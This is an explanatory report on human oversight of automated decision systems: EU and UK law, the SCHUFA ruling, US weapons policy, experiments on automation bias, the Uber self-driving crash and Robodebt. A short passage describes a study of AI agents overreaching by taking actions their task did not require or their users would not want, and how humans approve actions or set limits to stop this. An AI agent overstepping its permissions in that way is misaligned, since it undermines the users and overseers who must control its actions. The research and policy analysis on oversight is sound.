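Interpreting the output correctly is a separate requirement. If the software gives a loan applicant a 20% chance of default, about 80 of 100 such applicants would repay. An officer who takes the score to mean that this applicant won't repay has misunderstood it, even if refusing the loan is sound policy.

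An overseer must be able to override the system in a single case, by leaving it out of the decision or by disregarding or reversing its output. The overseer must also be able to stop the whole system, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". At the bank, a safe state might mean that new applications wait for an officer. Stopping the software would do harm if it then refused everyone whose application was pending.

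Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that expressly requires people to approve a result before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to intervene.

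The value of a double check depends on the two people checking separately. If each misses one false match in ten, two independent checkers will both miss only one in a hundred, but one in ten will still get through if the second simply endorses the first one's answer. The EDPS accordingly distinguishes reviewers who work in parallel, without seeing each other's judgments, from those who work in sequence. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception because these authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

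### What the deployer must add, and when

Even a well-designed system needs a capable overseer, so the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as the bank, to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The bank must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the software on them. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

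If a bank complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law, the Act treats its general duty to monitor the system as fulfilled. Deployers are also free to organise their own staff, so the law does not fix how many files an officer may handle in a day. An officer with 28.8 seconds per loan might have a good argument that the bank has failed to provide "necessary support", but the argument would have to rest on that general phrase.

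None of these duties yet binds anyone. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus, and lawmakers approved the part on AI in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring.
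- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Commission wanted to tie the rules' start date to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules generally apply to systems already on the market only if those systems change after the start date. A bank that installs lending software in 2027 and doesn't change its design might not be subject to Article 14 for years.

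### When a score is already a decision

The bank is already subject to an older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on contract or consent must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Applicants have to request this review, whereas Article 14 requires oversight even if nobody complains.

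Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot escape Article 22's rules on "solely" automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without influencing it, such as by clicking "confirm" on every refusal at a bank, the decision still counts as solely automated. For the involvement to be real, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

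The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A woman the judges called OQ had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase any errors. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret and said its customers made the lending decisions.

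In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU held that the concept of a "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score when a lender draws strongly on that score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. It also significantly affected the loan applicant, OQ, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

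The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The court closed that gap by applying Article 22 to the scoring company. Such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it, and the prohibition applies even if no applicant invokes it.

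Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the bank made no difference because staff followed the scores almost every time. That is a fair reading of the result, but the judges asked how much the outcome depended on the score and did not set a test for how thorough a review must be. Adding a token reviewer does not reduce that dependence, so the score would still fall under the rule.

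If lending software is right in 98% of cases, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time, and someone who never opens a file will agree 100% of the time. A regulator would have trouble telling the two apart from the agreement rate alone. A bank would need other evidence that its officers review cases carefully, such as how long they spend on a file, what they look up, and whether their overrides are correct.

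The other half of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise among member governments, Article 22 would remain a prohibition with limited exemptions. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would settle an argument about the exception for contracts. Applicants can now argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan contract because an officer could make the same decision. Under the draft, the fact that an officer could decide would not prevent the bank from automating the decision. Applicants would keep their right to human intervention, but more of them would reach a person only after the software had refused them.

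EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 21 October 2026). Parliament still had to settle its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

### Influence, competence or better decisions

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful.

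Under the same Act, organisations may now make most significant decisions without human involvement if they inform the people affected, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A British bank therefore has less reason than a German one to add a token human reviewer, because it can often let software decide openly if it provides these safeguards.

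The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, proposed a more demanding definition in a September 2025 paper, though it stressed that it was not interpreting the law. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. The loan officers whose 300 overrides removed 100 errors and added 200 had authority and influenced the results, so they could pass the data protection authorities' test if they were competent and looked at the relevant data. They would not meet the EDPS's definition, because they made the bank's decisions worse.

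A definition based on results is closer to what applicants need, but it is harder to enforce. A regulator can quickly check an officer's training and permissions. Checking whether the officer improves decisions requires knowing which decisions were right, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. As a fallback, the EDPS suggests that when staff rely heavily on a tool, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and apply effective oversight accordingly.

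### "Appropriate human judgment" over weapons

The US military uses a different standard. Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the January 2023 revision kept this central requirement. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that human judgment need not involve manual control of the weapon, and that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets.

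This is less than the control over individual attacks that the group Article 36 asked for, and closer to Wood's idea of control in advance. Besides relying on the commander's judgment, the 2023 version of the directive requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exemptions for some defensive systems.

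The American approach has the advantage of requiring a weapon to be examined before anyone depends on it. But the word "appropriate" is a weakness because it lets the military decide how much human judgment each weapon needs. An outsider who thinks a weapon allows too little judgment has no fixed minimum to cite.

UN diplomats have tried to combine the two vocabularies. The draft text that the chair of the Geneva talks circulated in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it, including limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. The group's mandate was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block agreement. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had called in 2023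 for a binding treaty by 2026, but no treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026.

### Who oversees, and who must prove that it works

All these rules give somebody a power to intervene. They differ more over who has to show that the power achieves anything.

| Rule | Who oversees | Main powers | Who must show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | People the deployer selects for competence, training and authority | Monitor, interpret, override, stop | The provider for the design; the deployer for staffing and use |
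| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with authority to change the decision | Hear the applicant and reconsider | The organisation responsible for the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | A person whose involvement is "meaningful" | Hear the applicant and reconsider | The organisation responsible for the decision |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Commanders and operators | Decide on the use of force; activate and deactivate the weapon | The military, through tests and senior review |
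| UN draft text (2025) | People acting for the state that uses the weapon | Limit targets, time, area and scale | No one yet, because the text is not binding |

In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU repeated that organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR's principles. Under the AI Act, suppliers of credit-scoring software will assess their own products before selling them. But none of these rules specifies a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A supplier might satisfy Article 14 with clear documentation, readable scores and a working stop button, and the bank might hire qualified officers. If those officers caught only 10 of the software's 200 daily errors, an applicant would still struggle to show which duty anyone had broken.

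### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Experiments give this claim considerable support. From this, he concluded that such policies can do harm, because they make it easier for governments to adopt systems they should have rejected.

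Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that often misjudges claimants, and it answers critics by promising that a caseworker will review every decision. The promise overcomes the political opposition but doesn't improve the software. When the software cuts off someone who was entitled to help, the agency and the supplier can hold the caseworker responsible for not stopping it, even though the caseworker didn't choose the software and wasn't given time to check it.

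The EDPS shares both concerns. It warns that organisations may use oversight to justify defective algorithms and may skip thorough testing because they expect staff to catch the errors. When an overseer misses an alert, it wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. Spatola (2026) raises a similar concern about American public agencies in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Maryland, Texas and other states have been adding requirements for human review, but Spatola argues that a tool meant mainly to save time can make reviewers less vigilant and reduce their review to "procedural theater".

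Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires a sound system as well as human oversight. Providers must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 deals especially with the risks that remain. The legal duties fall on the provider and the deployer, so a bank that overloads its officers cannot transfer its obligations to them. This reply answers Green's point about legitimacy only if regulators enforce the other requirements. It also does little to protect an officer whom the bank dismisses after a scandal, since employers can assign blame without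 going to court.

Another reply is that oversight often fails because organisations do it badly. Training that exposes staff to the system's actual failures can reduce automation bias, according to research the EDPS cites. Johann Laux would design institutions on the assumption that overseers will be biased or mistaken. According to the EDPS's summary, his 2023 proposal would require organisations to justify using a system, rotate supervisory roles, involve several people in decisions, publish tests of how well the oversight performs and answer to the courts. Laux is more hopeful than Green about what oversight can become, but he concedes much of Green's case because he also demands reasons and evidence.

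The right to contest a decision has a separate justification. A claimant gains something from being able to explain her circumstances to someone who can reverse a refusal, even if the agency's overall error rate stays the same. Green's evidence that people are poor at spotting a machine's errors is less relevant to this kind of review, because the claimant tells the reviewer where to look and can supply facts that the software never had. The evidence is still somewhat relevant, since a reviewer who trusts the score may not listen to her.

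Lawmakers could adopt Green's demand for evidence more easily than his other demands, and they could apply it even to private companies, which no legislature will vote on. A bank, for example, could add files with known errors to its officers' normal work and count how many they catch. Airport security already does something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. The software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then shows the screeners which ones they missed.

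## Experiments on how well people oversee automated decisions

Green's objection depends on the claim that most people are poor at catching a machine's mistakes. Researchers test this by giving people a task, showing them a machine's answer and letting them make the final decision. The researchers, unlike a bank, know every right answer, so they can count how often people accept bad advice and how often people reject good advice.

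### People and AI together, compared with the better of the two

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

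The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' *g*. This measure divides the difference between two average scores by the scores' standard deviation, a measure of their spread, and corrects for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the 10-point scale, the combination scored 6.4 points higher than the person alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of the two.

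The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows the contrast well, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for both of these tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
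|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, oversight is weakest where organisations are most likely to want AI, since they usually buy systems they expect to outperform their staff. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of doctors who are right 80% of the time and have to work out when a system that is right 90% of the time has made a mistake.

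The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in approving a loan, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), but that gain could have been due to chance. A bank might get better results by giving the software and the officer different parts of the job, but only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, too few to settle the question.

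Most of these experiments predate the wide use of generative AI, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a second meta-analysis, in which AI agents found the studies and extracted the data. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Dividing the work was associated with better results this time, but the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways.

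Results varied widely in both meta-analyses, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular bank. A bank also may not know in advance whether its officers or its software will perform better.

### How a good overseer can lower accuracy

Suppose the bank's software gets 95% of 10,000 loan decisions right. An officer reviews them all, catches 60% of the errors and overturns only 5% of the correct decisions. This officer sounds like a useful safeguard. But there are 500 errors to catch and 9,500 correct decisions to spoil, so the officer fixes 300 errors and adds 475. The total rises from 500 to 675, and accuracy falls from 95% to 93.25%:

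*0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9325*

To break even, the officer could overturn at most about 3.2% of the correct decisions. The same officer would improve the accuracy of a system that was right less than about 92.3% of the time. If the supplier improved the software until it was right 98% of the time, the officer's review would lower accuracy to 94.3%. Review that once raised accuracy can therefore start to lower it as the software improves, even if the officer does nothing differently.

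This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. The officer would still be worth having if each error they fixed was more than about 1.6 times as harmful as each error they added. That might be true of an officer who mostly stops ruinous loans and occasionally refuses a small loan by mistake.

Judging an overseer therefore requires measuring both the share of errors they catch and the share of correct decisions they overturn. If the bank tested its officers only by planting files with known errors in their work, it would learn that they catch an impressive 60% of errors, but not that they do damage by overturning 5% of correct decisions. It would also need to plant files with known correct decisions.

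### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that overseers catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

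The doctors given error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If all of the loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

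The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, incorrect AI advice made participants much less accurate than they were without AI.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and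 45.5%.

Studies measure automation bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, an experiment on parole decisions, measured how often participants agreed with the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a stricter measure, the rate at which people abandon a correct initial answer for the AI's wrong one. This is better evidence of bias, because someone who agrees with the AI may have reached the same conclusion independently.

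Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing their own kind of work. Experiments with online workers may therefore exaggerate how readily a loan officer would accept a faulty score, though the mammogram study shows that experts can also be badly misled.

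The experiments could also make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. In the Pakistani trial's flawed group, the AI was wrong in half of the cases, far more often than a bank would tolerate. An officer who meets one error in 50 files has less reason to keep looking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people gain less from paying attention as AI gets better, so a more accurate system can produce worse results once a person is involved.

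### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that are right. In a 2024 trial, 50 American doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to a large language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so the doctors who had access to it got almost none of the possible benefit. They may have distrusted its answers, but *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) notes another proposed explanation, that they lacked skill in prompting.

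*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) removed that difficulty by showing people the AI's recommendation directly. The study recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to lend to or hire.

The applicants were real people who had earlier done two tasks for the researchers. In one, they added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value, then decided how much to give back. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did in the relevant task.

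Some professionals decided alone, while others saw an AI system's grade for each applicant, broken down by characteristics such as income and education. Most of those who saw the grades would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Yet even when it graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. As a group, they earned no more than those who decided alone.

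Ignoring an algorithm's output is sometimes reasonable. In a randomised field experiment at a selective college, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found that showing admissions officers a more favourable score for an applicant barely changed the applicant's chance of admission. Different models scored the same applicant differently, so officers who gave the scores little weight protected applicants from an arbitrary choice of model.

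### Correcting discrimination or adding to it

Gaudeul and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to find out whether overseers prevent discrimination. They built a "fair" version of the AI, which left out applicants' gender and nationality, and a "generic" version, which used both and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

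Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians. Although they often rejected its advice in individual cases, it changed the overall pattern of their choices.

Participants also brought their own biases. Germans said they preferred German applicants and Italians said they preferred Italians, and participants' stated preferences affected their choices as much with either AI as without one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Bank officers can therefore reintroduce some of the discrimination that their bank has removed from its software, and they may fail to correct discrimination that the software contains.

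The result raises a problem for Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Explicitly warning these professionals about a specific bias did not make them follow the discriminatory system any less. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

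Reviewers did better in other experiments. Lu and Zhang worked with a large Asian microloan company and found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that reviewers made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both plenty of information about the borrower and an explanation from the machine. The parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), also reports that people made fairer decisions when they received explanations about fairness. The professionals in Italy and Germany had explanations too, so the content of an explanation and what else the reviewer knows probably matter more than whether the reviewer gets one.

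### What helps people override at the right time

Experiments in lending show that human involvement can make decisions worse or better. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which an algorithm produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriters. But in a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), people and an algorithm together made better loan decisions than either did alone.

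Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explained how the combination succeeded in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already very accurate, and the gains came from a few cases in which reviewers corrected its mistakes. Reviewers who disagreed too often made the decisions worse. Reviewers did best when they could see the algorithm's reasons and notice contradictions among them. Seeing the reasons didn't make them disagree much more often, but it helped them choose the right cases. The combination also reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. In terms of the earlier example, the reviewers caught a larger share of errors without overturning many more correct decisions.

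**Explanations.** The 2024 meta-analysis found no overall benefit from explanations, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. The difference may be partly due to the form of the explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI. Those who saw only a diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, did not clearly score higher.

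When the AI's top diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list accepted that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two formats. A list may look like a careful review of the alternatives even when its first item is wrong. However, GPT-4 itself was right 80% of the time when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for a single diagnosis and 65% for the top item on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better advice rather than better oversight.

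*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable each suggestion was, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so these doctors were still partly relying on AI to check AI. The trial can't separate the effects of the light and the accuracy figure, or show what would happen if all the models made the same mistake.

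*Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on whether hurried reviewers trust a machine more, and says the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The effort of making a correction may be a clearer problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra work. This supports Sterz and colleagues' warning about requiring a report for every override.

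The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not prevent automation bias. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial could not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

**Incentives.** Online workers have little reason to check a machine carefully, and in the 2026 meta-analysis they gained less from AI than other participants did. But money alone is not enough. The professionals in Italy and Germany ignored profitable advice. They didn't learn whether their choices were right as they went along, so they couldn't discover that the AI was better. Loan officers have a similar problem if defaults take years to appear.

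Everett and colleagues tested whether 70 American doctors did better when they gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which should make it harder for the AI's answer to sway them. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better.

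Judging first may still be useful despite this result. The AI scored close to 90% alone, so the doctors had much to gain from being swayed by it. Judging first should help most when the AI is wrong, and the researchers did not plant any errors. Unexpectedly, when the doctors judged first, their answers also seemed to influence the AI's opinion, even though it was instructed to analyse each case independently.

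Keeping human and AI judgments separate has a clearer benefit when someone combines them afterwards. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors that partly cancelled out. A bank could have officers assess difficult applications without seeing the score, then send any disagreements to a second officer. This would take more staff time than a quick review, but the officers' assessments would add information that automatic approval would not.

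### Approving beforehand or monitoring during use

In nearly all of these experiments, people make a decision before anything takes effect. The experiments therefore provide evidence about human-in-the-loop arrangements but very little about people who watch a running system and intervene. Unlike a reviewer who is shown each case, someone monitoring a system first has to notice that something needs judging.

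*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer to the comparison. Its participants supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day. Some allowed or denied every action, some left each decision to an automated reviewer, and some set standing rules before the agent began. The study distinguishes between mistakenly letting the agent do something its task did not require and mistakenly letting it do something the user would not have wanted. It can compare approving each action with setting limits in advance, but it has no group that watches the agent work and stops it when necessary, so it does not test human-on-the-loop control.

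Probably neither arrangement is always better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's usage data, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. They may have learned where their attention is most useful, or they may trust the agent more and give it harder work that goes wrong more often. Usage data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because users chose for themselves how to supervise.

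A fair test would randomly assign similar people to either approve or monitor the same system's decisions, then count both the harm they prevented and the good decisions they blocked. It would also have to last long enough for people to get bored. The doctors in these trials spent about an hour on a handful of written cases, while a loan officer may watch a mostly reliable system for months.

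## Human oversight in deployed systems

Official inquiries into real failures can show what short experiments miss, such as how an overseer's attention fades on a familiar job. They also look at the managers who designed the job, and at who took the blame for the failure.

### A monitor on the loop: Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving and would continue unless Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, intervened. She had to watch the road, take over in an emergency and note unusual events on a tablet. Uber required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

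The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
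| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and Herzberg comes within an attentive driver's normal view |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 1.0 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber built in the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

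Vasquez could still have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on Vasquez's phone for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on another phone.

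Vasquez had the power to stop the car and a clear view of the road, so in Sterz and colleagues' terms the missing condition was self-control. Uber had made self-control hard to maintain. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the year before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones, so managers had reason to know the problem went beyond one person.

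Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car had warned Vasquez that the automated mode was switching off, and she took the wheel three seconds later. One incident proves little, but this one fits the idea that people are much better at responding to a clear signal than at watching for a rare event without one.

Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo later simulated the system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Disabling the system made the car more dependent on human control and less safe.

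### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

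The NTSB does not decide legal liability, and only Vasquez, the car's operator, faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis" for charging Uber and referred Vasquez's conduct to the police (Insurance Journal, 2019). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

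LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez, the backup driver, "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of an operator with limited control over a system a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and shields the company and its technology. Santoni de Sio and colleagues likewise warn that a person can remain legally liable for a system without being able to control it effectively.

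Vasquez is an imperfect example because she could have steered the car and was breaking a rule Uber had taught her. The stronger complaint is that only she faced criminal charges. Managers who knew that operators used their phones, and still removed the second person from the car, also meet much of the tracing condition.

Punishing the operator also did not fix the system's faults, which only Uber could repair. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and ended the one-second pause. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash.

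### Robodebt: taking the reviewer out

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported with tax office records. Compliance officers looked into mismatches, reviewing about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. In 2015 the government began to automate this work in a scheme known as Robodebt. The aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" at the department, according to a royal commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

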